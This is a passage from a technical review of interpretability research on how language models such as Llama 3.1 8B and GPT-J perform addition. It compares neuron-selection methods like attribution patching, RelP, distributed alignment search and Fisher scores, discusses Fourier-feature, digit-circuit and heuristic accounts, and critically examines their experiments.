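Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification. In this task the model reads that two people went somewhere and one of them gave something away, then has to name the recipient. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also correlated better with exact patching in models from the Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. A few very large errors can bring a correlation close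 to zero even when most estimates are decent, so the 0.006 doesn't show that the gradient estimates were worthless. The comparison also used whole MLP outputs on a language task, and its result may not hold for single neurons in arithmetic.

Arithmetic does appear in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025. It tests how well a method finds circuits of attention heads and whole MLP layers. The score is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better. Arora and colleagues added RelP to the published results for Llama 3.1:

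| Method | Arithmetic | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, components | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Same, with integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Same, with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| RelP, edges | 0.00 | 0.08 |

For arithmetic, scoring edges instead of components matters far more than choosing between gradients and RelP. Three methods are at 0.01 or below, so the arithmetic task can no longer distinguish between them. Even plain attribution patching is good enough at this coarse level, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it picks the right neurons within a layer.

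### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoders

Many researchers doubt that single neurons are the right units for circuits, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common alternative is to use features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Arora and colleagues tested whether using SAEs gives smaller circuits for subject–verb agreement, where Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They selected units on 300 pairs of prompts for each of four sentence types and tested the circuits on 40 others.

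Arora and colleagues measured faithfulness with the usual formula, and completeness by applying the same formula to what remains after removing the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the 4,096 coordinates of the MLP outputs, which is another reason to be cautious about studies that call those coordinates neurons. The SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than the neuron circuits, but the difference disappeared when they selected the neurons with RelP.

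On the order of 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb form, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. These counts treat the same neuron at two token positions as two units. RelP also needed only one backward pass per prompt, while integrated gradients needed ten. These results are a good reason to use neurons, which need no additional training and reproduce the model's activations exactly. They are a less useful guide to the size of an addition circuit, because choosing between two forms of a verb is a much smaller task than choosing among hundreds of sums.

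### Neurons whose attribution tracks the last digit

For addition, Arora and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They used the version of RelP that needs no source prompt, multiplying each neuron's activation by the modified gradient of the sum of the five highest logits. On each prompt they kept the neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of that sum, except for 12 that are active on almost any text.

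They then looked for neurons whose attribution depends on the last digit of the answer (the answer modulo 10). For the digit 7, for example, they split the prompts into those whose sum ends in 7 and the rest. For each neuron they calculated the AUROC, the probability that a random prompt from the first group has a higher attribution than a random prompt from the second. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the attribution does no better than chance at telling the groups apart, while values near 0 or 1 mean that it separates them almost perfectly.

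Every digit had at least one neuron with an AUROC above 0.9. The table gives the highest AUROC for each digit, along with that neuron's average share of the output measure on sums that end in that digit. On all other sums, the average share was at most 0.04%.

| Last digit | Layer and neuron | AUROC | Share of output measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28, 9319 | 0.955 | 1.13% |
| 1 | 21, 10677 | 0.999 | 2.40% |
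| 2 | 28, 11237 | 0.998 | 3.67% |
| 3 | 28, 3626 | 0.952 | 1.24% |
| 4 | 21, 9891 | 0.939 | 0.80% |
| 5 | 28, 10278 | 0.995 | 1.93% |
| 6 | 21, 7106 | 0.981 | 1.58% |
| 7 | 23, 9990 | 0.997 | 1.64% |
| 8 | 28, 9154 | 0.945 | 1.20% |
| 9 | 22, 6220 | 0.977 | 1.00% |

With a looser cut-off (at least 0.8 or at most 0.2), about 40 neurons qualify, all in layers 19 to 31. Some contribute to answers with two different final digits. For example, neuron 10436 in layer 28 contributes to answers ending in 7 when its activation is negative and, more weakly, to answers ending in 6 when it is positive.

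As a check, Arora and colleagues repeated the search using the answer modulo each number from 2 to 9. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, AUROCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. For 2 and 5, they found one neuron that favours odd sums and one in the last layer that has a negative effect when the sum isn't divisible by 5. For 4, 6 and 8, almost no neurons exceeded 0.8. The control is valuable because a search over thousands of neurons could turn up good matches by chance, but this one found good matches only for numbers that share a factor with 10. The result also casts some doubt on labels such as Nikankin and colleagues' "divisible by 8", although their example came from subtraction.

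The search for the tens digit also found many neurons, but their patterns were noisier. Arora and colleagues suspect that these neurons may track the approximate size of the sum, but that can't be true of all of them. A tens digit of 4 occurs in sums from 40 to 49 and from 140 to 149, and a neuron that responded to only one of these ranges would reach an AUROC of about 0.77 at most. Neuron 568 in layer 22 reaches 0.965, so it must respond to both ranges.

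A more basic problem with reading these neurons as digit detectors is that the output measure changes from prompt to prompt, because the five highest logits usually include the correct answer. A neuron with the same activation on every prompt and a value vector that promotes numbers ending in 7 would have high attribution when the answer ends in 7 and low attribution otherwise, although it detects nothing. Plotting the activations alone, as Nikankin and colleagues did, would show whether the neurons detect digits. Arora and colleagues also report no ablation or steering of the addition neurons. They did steer neurons in a different task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Changing the activation of a single neuron there switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 examples.

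### Recovering known addition neurons

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) checked gradient attribution against 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that Feucht and colleagues had already linked to addition. Feucht and colleagues had identified these neurons from what their value vectors write, and had found that the model reuses many of them for calculations with hours, months and weekdays. Shilov and colleagues scored every neuron in that layer by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the top token's log probability. They averaged the scores over 256 prompts of each type and counted how many known neurons were among the top 40.

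| Task | Known neurons | Found in the top 40 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of numbers | 28 | 17 | 60.7% |
| Hours | 26 | 20 | 76.9% |
| Months | 16 | 13 | 81.3% |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 | 93.3% |

Forty random neurons out of 14,336 would include fewer than 0.1 of the 28 on average, so the two methods clearly agree. For addition, though, the gradient ranking misses 11 known neurons, and 23 of its top 40 aren't on the list. Some of those 23 may be errors, and others may be addition neurons that the earlier search missed. The test can't distinguish the two, because the list also came from a selection method.

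The averages also weight prompts unequally, because the gradient of a log probability shrinks as the model becomes more certain. Other things being equal, a prompt whose top token has a probability of 0.9 counts 100 times as much as one whose top token has a probability of 0.999. The ranking may therefore reflect mainly the sums the model was unsure about. Using a logit difference instead of the log probability would avoid this.

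### Eight scores on ordinary text

After this preliminary recovery test, Shilov and colleagues ran a much larger search on ordinary text rather than a chosen task. They took ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and selected the five highest-scoring neurons per layer at the last token of each prompt. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They then used an algorithm to divide the linked neurons into communities of up to 128, and tested these communities on new prompts.

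They measure changes in the prediction by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. If the model was certain of a token, a divergence of 0.7 means that its probability has fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 means about 82%. A community explains a prompt if it passes three tests within at least one layer:

- Ablating the community changes the prediction by at least 0.7.
- Ablating all the layer's neurons, except a few that are active on most text, also changes it by at least 0.7.
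- Keeping only the community and those few neurons changes it by at most 0.2.

The communities explained 10.3% of the new prompts. In a smaller comparison, Shilov and colleagues built communities with eight different neuron scores and tested them all on the same 852,263 prompts:

| Score used to select neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient, model's top token | 9.94% |
| Standardized activation × gradient | 9.04% |
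| Activation × gradient, actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient, margin between top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of value vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardized activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

Gradients clearly help, and multiplying by the activation helps further. The exact choice of output measure matters less. Weighting the activation by the length of the value vector gains almost nothing, probably because a long vector may not point in a direction that affects the prediction.

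Shilov and colleagues made the shuffled baseline by taking successful communities found with the gradient score and exchanging their members within each layer. The baseline therefore consists of influential neurons in the wrong groups, and it would probably do better than neurons drawn at random from the whole model. For this reason, the comparison does not show that activation-only scores are worse than picking neurons at random. The results also depend on the communities each score leads to, so a score could do badly because its neurons are hard to group. The Fisher score, which requires labelled classes, was not among the eight scores compared.

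### An addition community of eight neurons

One of the communities, a group of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19, passes the tests on a range of addition prompts. One prompt ends with "are 43 active cases (40 at the border and". The intact model continues with "three", at a probability of 0.88. With the eight neurons ablated, the top prediction is "four", at 0.65. The model still predicts a small number written as a word but gets the arithmetic wrong. A separate community of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 supports multiplication and division. Without it, the model completes "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of 47.

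Layers 18 and 19 together have 28,672 MLP neurons, so keeping only eight of them and a few that are always active is a severe test. But all other layers remain intact, including the later ones where Arora and colleagues found most of their last-digit neurons, so the test shows only that the eight neurons can do these two layers' part of the calculation. Shilov and colleagues also examine only the last token, so they can't find neurons that process the operands earlier in the prompt.

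They haven't reported what each of the eight neurons contributes, but they did test a community of six that makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing all six neurons gave a KL divergence of 4.56, and keeping only the strongest reduced it to 0.68. But removing only that neuron left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six intact. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

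## Selecting neurons by what they write, and what addition neurons compute

A gradient estimate reflects a neuron's value vector only in combination with what the later layers do to it, but researchers can also examine the vector directly. If they already know which directions in the residual stream carry the sum, neurons whose value vectors point in those directions are natural candidates for producing it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) applied this criterion to Llama 3.1 8B and found the 28 neurons in layer 18 that Shilov and colleagues later tried to recover with gradients. The same neurons help the model answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?"

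### Finding the directions that carry the sum

The directions come from distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. Patching the whole residual stream at the final token can transfer the sum from one prompt to another, but it also transfers everything else in the stream. Distributed alignment search looks for a small number of directions that are enough to transfer the sum. With 20 + 13 as the base and 6 + 8 as the source, it works like this:

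1. The researcher picks a layer and a token position and records the two streams there, h_base and h_source.
2. A matrix R holds k directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other. They start as a rough guess.
3. The program replaces only the part of the base stream that lies along these directions: new stream = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base).
4. The model finishes its computation from the new stream. If the directions carry the sum, it should answer 14 instead of 33.
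5. Gradient descent adjusts R to make 14 more probable, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The program repeats this for thousands of pairs.
6. The researcher tests the final R on other pairs and counts how often the model gives the expected answer.

Suppose the stream had only two entries and R held the single direction (0.6, 0.8). If the base stream is (1, 2) and the source stream is (3, 1), their components along R are 2.2 and 2.6. The swap adds 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base, which gives (1.24, 2.32). The base stream's component along R is now 2.6, matching the source, and its component perpendicular to R is unchanged.

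Feucht and colleagues ran the search separately for each of four tasks, with up to 8 directions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and addition. They also searched for directions that carry each input. The table shows how often swapping the best directions around the layer-18 MLP had the expected effect on test pairs.

| Task | First input, before the MLP | Amount added, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
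|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

In the months task, the figure for the first input falls by about 80 points once the layer 18 MLP has added its output, and the result becomes available at the same point. This is good evidence that the MLP combines the two inputs. The evidence is weaker for addition itself, because neither operand can be swapped reliably even before the MLP. Earlier layers may already have begun to combine them.

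The search could find directions that just happen to work, because with 16 directions R contains 65,536 adjustable numbers, and each search used only 3,584 training pairs. Testing on new pairs helps guard against this, but less for the small tasks. The model answers only about 70 of the 98 weekday questions correctly, so the test pairs are mostly new combinations of questions already used in the search.

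Patching between tasks is a stronger test, since the directions for each task came from a separate search. When Feucht and colleagues patched from "6+8=" into a question about months, using the combined directions of both tasks, the model tended to answer February, the month that corresponds to 14. The reverse patch, from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, made the model answer 14. This worked for more than 60% of the months questions, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100.

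The model therefore seems to add first and convert the sum into a month later. This would also explain why it solves every months question whose sum stays within 12 but only 55% of those that run past December. Even when it gets a months question wrong, patching into addition produces the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the mistake often lies in the conversion. Weekdays fit this account less well, because the patching results make sense only if Monday counts as 5, while a different experiment works best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

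### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

To find neurons that add to the result, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each value vector v lies within the result directions:

ω = length of Rᵀv / length of v

A value of 1 means the neuron writes only along these directions, and 0 means it writes nothing along them. The researchers kept neurons with ω above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye from the distribution for addition. At 0.4, only 16% of the vector's squared length lies along these directions, but a random vector of 4,096 entries would have an ω of about 0.06 for 16 directions, so the selected neurons are far from typical.

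Twenty-eight neurons pass the threshold for addition, and fewer pass it for each of the other tasks. Every neuron selected for another task is also selected for addition, except one selected for hours. The other lists are shorter partly because of the method. Months and weekdays have only eight directions, so a random vector has an ω of about 0.04, and the same threshold is harder to reach.

The criterion uses only the model's weights and R, so scoring a neuron requires no further runs once the search is done. It also finds neurons whose output isn't yet in the form of an answer. Nikankin and colleagues converted value vectors directly into scores for output tokens. That works for neurons that promote particular numbers, but in layer 18 the sum still has to pass through 13 more layers, and for a months question it never becomes a number token.

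However, ω contains no information about activations, so a neuron with the same activation on every prompt could have a high ω without contributing to the calculation. Feucht and colleagues therefore tested the selected neurons by ablation. The table gives the model's accuracy after they zeroed every neuron in layer 18 except the selected 28, after they zeroed only those 28, and after they reversed the signs of the 28 activations.

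| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept | The 28 set to zero | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers 1–100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |
| Weekdays, adding 1–7 | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Months, adding 1–12 | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
| Hours, adding 1–24 | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |

For addition, removing 28 neurons lowers accuracy by about 70 points, while removing the other 14,308 in the layer lowers it by 8. This contrast is more convincing than a comparison with 28 random neurons would be, but it covers only one layer. The MLPs in the other layers keep running and still let the model solve a quarter of the sums without the 28 neurons.

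The results also depend on the wording. When the question is about the time of a flight, the unmodified model answers 39.5% correctly. Keeping only the 28 selected neurons in the layer reduces this to 20.3%, and removing them reduces it to 23.0%. The rest of the layer therefore matters about as much as the selected neurons here, perhaps because the model has to do more than add.

### A sum as a set of phases

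Feucht and colleagues next plotted each neuron's average activation against the sum. The activations rise and fall at regular intervals of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Such periodic components are known as Fourier features, after the mathematician who showed how to build functions out of waves. A Fourier feature represents a number by its position on a circle, called its phase. With a period of 10, the number moves once around the circle every ten steps, so 4, 14 and 24 share a position. For a sum of 14, the phases in the three shortest periods are:

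| Period | Turns around the circle | Phase | What the phase reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14/2 = 7 | 0° | The number is even |
| 5 | 14/5 = 2.8 | 288° | The remainder after division by 5 is 4 |
| 10 | 14/10 = 1.4 | 144° | The last digit is 4 |

Phases make addition easy because adding two numbers means adding their turns. In the period of 10, 6 is 0.6 of a turn and 8 is 0.8. Together they make 1.4 turns, which ends at 0.4, the position of 14. The longer periods help separate 14 from 4 and 24.

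The shorter periods help separate neighbouring numbers more clearly, even though the period of 10 already determines the other two phases in the table. Suppose the model scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between its phase and the phase of the sum. With only the period of 10, the correct answer 14 scores 1, but 13 and 15 score 0.81. If the model adds the scores for all three periods, 14 scores 3 and answers with any other last digit score at most 0.5.

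Two of the 28 neurons have a period of 2. Neuron 10297 is active when one of the numbers being added is even and the other is odd, and neuron 1712 is active when both are even. When Feucht and colleagues set only these two neurons to zero, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours, as the cosine scores would suggest.

To find the circles in the residual stream, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the sine and cosine of the sum for every period up to 150. The value vectors in each group of neurons write to the circle whose period matches the group's activations. Within a group, these vectors point in different directions on the circle, and their weighted total points roughly to the phase of the sum. For "four hours after 18:00", for example, the total in the period-5 circle points to 22, which has the same position as 2.

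The evidence is strongest for the short periods. The probes clearly detect periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, but the signal for longer periods spreads over many neighbouring values. This spread is expected if the stream also contains the rough size of the sum, because a probe can use that size to approximate any slow wave. Feucht and colleagues chose the periods 50 and 100 partly because people count in base 10. They also suspect that the selection missed some neurons with long periods, because the model with only the 28 neurons in layer 18 fails mostly when both operands are large.

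They also tried steering the model with the phases. For "four months after March", where the sum is 7, they set the phases to those of 6 and expected the model to answer June. This worked on average across prompts, but only when they made the phase signal ten times its normal strength, and it largely failed on some prompts. So the phases affect the answer, but other information evidently does too.

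### From two numbers to one

Adding phases inside a network takes some work, because the MLP receives sines and cosines rather than angles. The standard formula is

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

which requires multiplying a quantity from one operand by a quantity from the other. The gated neurons in Llama models already multiply two responses, S(g·x) and u·x. Feucht and colleagues found that in the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons are "split", which means that one input vector responds mainly to the starting time and the other mainly to the number of hours added. In neuron 8887, the first response is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the number of hours added leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Both are strong for "six hours after 15:00", so the neuron is active for a result of 21.

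This explanation doesn't carry over directly to plain addition, where both input vectors of each of the 28 neurons respond to both operands. The function S also reduces negative values to nearly zero, so the neuron doesn't compute an exact product. Nobody has yet shown that the neurons together implement the formula.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had already proposed this kind of calculation for GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They described the representation of each number a by its size and its phases in four periods:

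a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A circle stretched along a line forms a helix, so they call this representation a generalized helix. It describes a number with only nine quantities. To test it, they replaced the residual stream at the first operand in GPT-J with the helix's prediction and measured how much the correct answer's logit recovered. The logit recovered by 7.21 with the helix, compared with 8.34 with the real stream and 3.09 with a polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

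"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" argues that the model combines the helices that represent a and b into a helix for a + b. This is called the Clock algorithm because it resembles turning the hand of a clock. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the final token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits.

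To study single neurons, Kantamneni and Tegmark used attribution patching to select 4,587 in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. With the others mean-ablated, the model still solved 80% of the prompts. They replaced the input to each selected neuron's nonlinear function with a fitted combination of waves in a, b and a + b. With these fitted values, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, and GPT-J has no gates that would do the multiplication in that step. The helix for the sum explains less of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B than of the other two models they studied.

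An earlier paper, *Pre-Trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024), reports that in a fine-tuned GPT-2, the MLPs mainly use long periods to approximate the size of the answer, while attention mainly handles short periods, such as whether the answer is even. That division doesn't fit layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, where MLP neurons cover the short periods too. The two models may have learned different arrangements.

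### One neuron, three descriptions

Three research groups would describe a neuron that is active when the result leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 5 in different ways. Nikankin and colleagues would call it a modulo heuristic, one rule among many. Baeumel and colleagues would call it a fragment of a units circuit, because such results always end in 4 or 9. Feucht and colleagues would call it a component with a period of 5. These descriptions suggest different accounts of how the whole model works, but the experiments behind them can hardly distinguish between those accounts at the level of one neuron.

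They do imply slightly different activations. A strict rule would make the neuron active for a remainder of 4 and equally inactive for all others. A smooth wave would make it partly active for the remainders on either side:

| Remainder after division by 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wave with period 5 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

Both neurons would have an infinite Fisher score for the units, since the units digits completely determine their activations. Both would also pass the heuristic test, which looks only at a neuron's most active prompts, if their value vectors promoted the matching answers. Finding a period of 5 wouldn't distinguish them either, because the strict rule is mathematically the sum of a constant and two equally strong waves, with periods of 5 and 2.5. A researcher would have to look for the second wave,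 and Feucht and colleagues probed only whole-number periods.

Baeumel and colleagues tried to connect their circuits to the heuristics by making heatmaps of how the 20 highest-scoring neurons in each circuit and layer respond to each digit pair. Many of these neurons showed patterns like those Nikankin and colleagues had described. For example, neuron 136 in layer 19, from the units circuit, responds to even results, and neuron 2705 in layer 23, from the hundreds circuit, responds to results from 900 to 999.

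A neuron's heuristic type usually matched its digit circuit, and Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be parts of digit circuits rather than an alternative to them. They call these results preliminary, and the match is less informative than it looks. Whether a sum is even depends only on its units digit, so an even-number neuron could hardly score high for any other digit. For a three-digit number, "between 900 and 999" and "hundreds digit 9" are the same condition. Averaging over the other digits also hides any response to them. The heatmaps show that heuristics and digit circuits often describe the same neurons, but not which description is more basic.

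For short periods, the digit and Fourier descriptions are also largely interchangeable. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the last digit, and Levy and Geva found that the code for a single digit is circular. If a number has remainder 4 when divided by 5, its last digit is 4 or 9, and a neuron with a period of 2 can distinguish the two.

The two descriptions differ for a wave with a period of 20. This wave reverses sign when the tens digit increases by 1 and the units digit stays the same, so its average for any given units digit is zero if all result digits are equally common. The tens digit explains about 82% of the wave's variance if the wave peaks in the middle of a block of ten, between 4 and 5, but none if it peaks at the boundary between two blocks. A neuron with its peak at the boundary would be useful for addition, but the Fisher score would miss it at every position.

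*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an account that combines elements of all three. It studies Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using features of a trained substitute for the model's MLP layers rather than neurons. As Baeumel and colleagues summarize it, one path estimates the rough size of the result while another determines the units digit. For 36 + 59, the first path might narrow the answer to between 88 and 97, and the second would then only have to indicate that it ends in 5. Some features on the second path resemble entries in an addition table, such as one that responds to operands ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. These operand endings are a digit pair in exactly the sense of the Fisher score, but the feature could also be a rule in a bag of heuristics.

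### Carries, large numbers and other tasks

The descriptions disagree most clearly about carries. If each column has its own circuit, something has to pass the carry to the next column. If the model adds using phases, it needs no separate carry signal, because a wave with a period of 100 depends on both of the last two digits. A path that estimates the size of the sum doesn't need one either.

The carry test by Baeumel and colleagues can help to compare these accounts. It replaced the units neurons for 347 + 231 = 578 with those from 347 + 415 = 762. After the patch, the short periods should indicate a number ending in 2, while the long periods and any estimate of size should still indicate 578. The closest number to 578 that ends in 2 is 582. With a period of 20, for example, the cosine score is 0.31 for 582 and −0.31 for 572. So phases and rough size both favour 582, whereas independent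 digits favour 572.

Phases favour the answer without the carry when the source's units digit is less than five below the base's, because that answer is then the closest number. If the experimenters drew the digits evenly, 42% of their pairs would favour the carry, 42% would favour no carry, and the rest would be ties, so the two answers should gain about equally on average. But the answer without the carry gained much more, which counts against the simplest version of the Fourier account and in favour of separate digits. The published results are averages over all the pairs. Sorting the pairs by the distance between the two units digits would be a more direct test, because only the Fourier account predicts that this distance matters.

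The range of numbers may partly explain the disagreement. The digit experiments use results with three digits, while the neuron-level Fourier experiments use sums up to about 200. Waves with periods up to 100 can't distinguish 14 from 114, which may be why patching from months into addition sometimes gave an answer 100 too high. Above 100, a model also needs a component such as the linear part of the helix or a separate code for the hundreds. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark saw the representation change abruptly at 100, so their helix for two-digit numbers can't simply be extended to three digits.

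Accuracy on unusual numbers should also depend on which ranges training covered if the model uses a bag of heuristics, because a rule for results between 150 and 180 is useless at 850. Phase addition should work equally well wherever the model represents the operands accurately. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of a more complex mechanism, and some results from other tasks support this view. The helix did worse than nine or fewer general-purpose directions from a principal component analysis when GPT-J had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve x − a = 0.

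The results for months and weekdays count against one version of the heuristic account, in which each neuron has memorized a rule about particular number tokens. A rule tied to the token "8" would not apply to "August", yet the same neurons respond in the same way to both. Any such rules must therefore apply to a more general code for numbers. This transfer doesn't favour phases over digits, because a neuron for sums ending in 4 could help with "six months after August" just as well as with 6 + 8. If anything, the periods favour a connection with digits. A model that added months modulo 12 would need a period of 12, but layer 18 uses 2, 5 and 10, the periods at which the last decimal digit or its properties repeat.

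## Does a neuron that distinguishes digits take part in the addition?

Periods, heuristics and digit pairs all describe when a neuron is active, but a neuron can respond to a digit without helping to add it. Baeumel and colleagues infer the one from the other. They write that a neuron with a high Fisher score "likely participates" in the addition circuit for that digit position. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

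1. The neuron's activation reliably tracks the digit pair in one column.
2. A neuron that tracks a digit pair is likely to help compute with it.
3. The neuron therefore probably belongs to the circuit for that digit.

The Fisher score measures how well a neuron's activation distinguishes digits. It contains no information about whether the neuron takes part in the addition, because it leaves out everything that happens after the activation.

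### Why tracking might imply computing

A decent argument supports the second premise. Training adjusts a neuron's input vectors only through gradients that pass back through its output. If later layers never responded to its value vector, those gradients would be zero, and training would not push the neuron toward detecting digits. A sharply tuned digit neuron is therefore probably useful for something.

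A neuron that distinguishes digits may be used for something other than addition, since language models also process dates, prices and page numbers. Neuron 10436 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct seems to contribute to sums ending in 7, but its automatically generated description in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* mentions years ending in 7 in texts about US presidents and historical timelines. Another neuron could respond to the same digits and affect only the model's predictions about years.

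A neuron can also pass the Fisher threshold without being tuned to digits. In Baeumel and colleagues' addition prompts, only the six operand digits vary. Attention copies them into the residual stream at the "=" sign, where later neurons get their input, so all the variance in those neurons' activations comes from the digits. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of three parts, one for each column, with equal variances. Each digit pair then explains a third of the variance, and the neuron scores 0.33/0.67, or 0.5, at all three positions. If the units pair instead explains 40% of the variance and the other two pairs explain 30% each, the scores are 0.67, 0.43 and 0.43. At a threshold of 0.6, the neuron enters the units circuit, although most of its variance comes from the other two columns.

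Any neuron of this additive kind must score at least 0.5 for at least one column, because three shares that add up to 100% can't all be below a third. Real neurons also respond to combinations of columns, which lowers all three scores, and Baeumel and colleagues don't report by how much. Still, this minimum may partly explain why their circuits include about 60% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers.

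A check that needs little compute would be to create neurons with random input vectors, apply them to the same residual stream, and compute their Fisher scores. These neurons would have no value vectors, so they could not belong to any circuit. If a large share of them passed the threshold, passing it would be weak evidence that a real neuron takes part in the addition. Baeumel and colleagues report no such baseline.

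### Four cases and a relay

The invented neurons in the next table show how a neuron's Fisher score can fail to match its causal effect. The model is solving 347 + 231, and the output measure is the logit of 578 minus the logit of 573. The second and third columns give each neuron's average activation on prompts with the units pairs 7 + 1 and 1 + 2. Activations have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. The slope is how much the output measure rises per unit of activation. The source prompt for patching has 1 + 2 in the units.

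| Neuron | 7 + 1 | 1 + 2 | Slope | Fisher score | Effect of patching | Effect of zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Unused | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Idle | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relay | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | −1 | −1 |

The Fisher score correctly classifies the contributing neuron and the idle one. The unused neuron is a false positive because it tracks the digits as well as the contributing neuron does, but its value vector points in a direction the later layers don't respond to.

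Whether the constant neuron appears to matter depends on the intervention. Patching and mean ablation have no effect, because both replace its activation with the same value. Only zeroing shows that the answer depends on the neuron. Its activation carries no information about whether the units digit is 8 or 3, so the Fisher score correctly excludes it from an account of how the model distinguishes the two. But a researcher who zeroes everything outside the circuit would also zero this neuron, and the remaining network might fail without it.

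Some neurons in real models may fit this case. Shilov and colleagues set aside 17 "always on" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, each among the five most important in its layer on more than 20% of their prompts. Arora and colleagues excluded 12 by hand from their circuits for the instruction-tuned version because they appeared in every dataset. At least three neurons are on both lists, in layers 2, 5 and 13. Those layers come before the operands reach the final token, but four of the 12 are in layers 16 to 23, where the addition takes place. Neither group reports how much these neurons vary with the digits or how removing them affects the sums. They may not be constant in the sense of the table, because a neuron that is active on every prompt can still be more active on some digits than on others.

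A relay neuron passes one operand's digit to later neurons, which do the addition. It is the hardest to tell apart from a neuron that helps do the addition, because patching either one changes the answer. Neuron 425 in layer 15 and neuron 232 in layer 17 each respond to a single operand digit and may be relays. Nobody has patched them individually, and their activations alone can't show whether they are relays.

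Whether a relay belongs in the circuit depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. Llama 3 8B receives 231 as one token, so it has to extract the final 1 before adding it to the 7. A neuron that does this performs a necessary step of column addition. However, Baeumel and colleagues describe their circuits as groups of neurons that generate the digits of the result, and a relay doesn't fit that description.

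### What patching the group can settle

Baeumel and colleagues can reply that they did not rely on the Fisher score alone, because they call the selected neurons candidates and then test them by patching. This is a good reply to the objection that the circuits are mere correlations. Patching the units group made the intended answer the model's top choice in 51% of pairs, so some of the neurons in that group must affect the units digit, at least in combination.

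The test doesn't show how many of the patched neurons contribute. If ten neurons in a group of 100 contribute and the other 90 are unused, patching all 100 has the same effect as patching the ten, so the experiment can't distinguish this group from one in which every neuron contributes. Choosing the threshold by the size of the effect helps exclude neurons that disturb the answer, but not unused ones, because including them doesn't change the effect.

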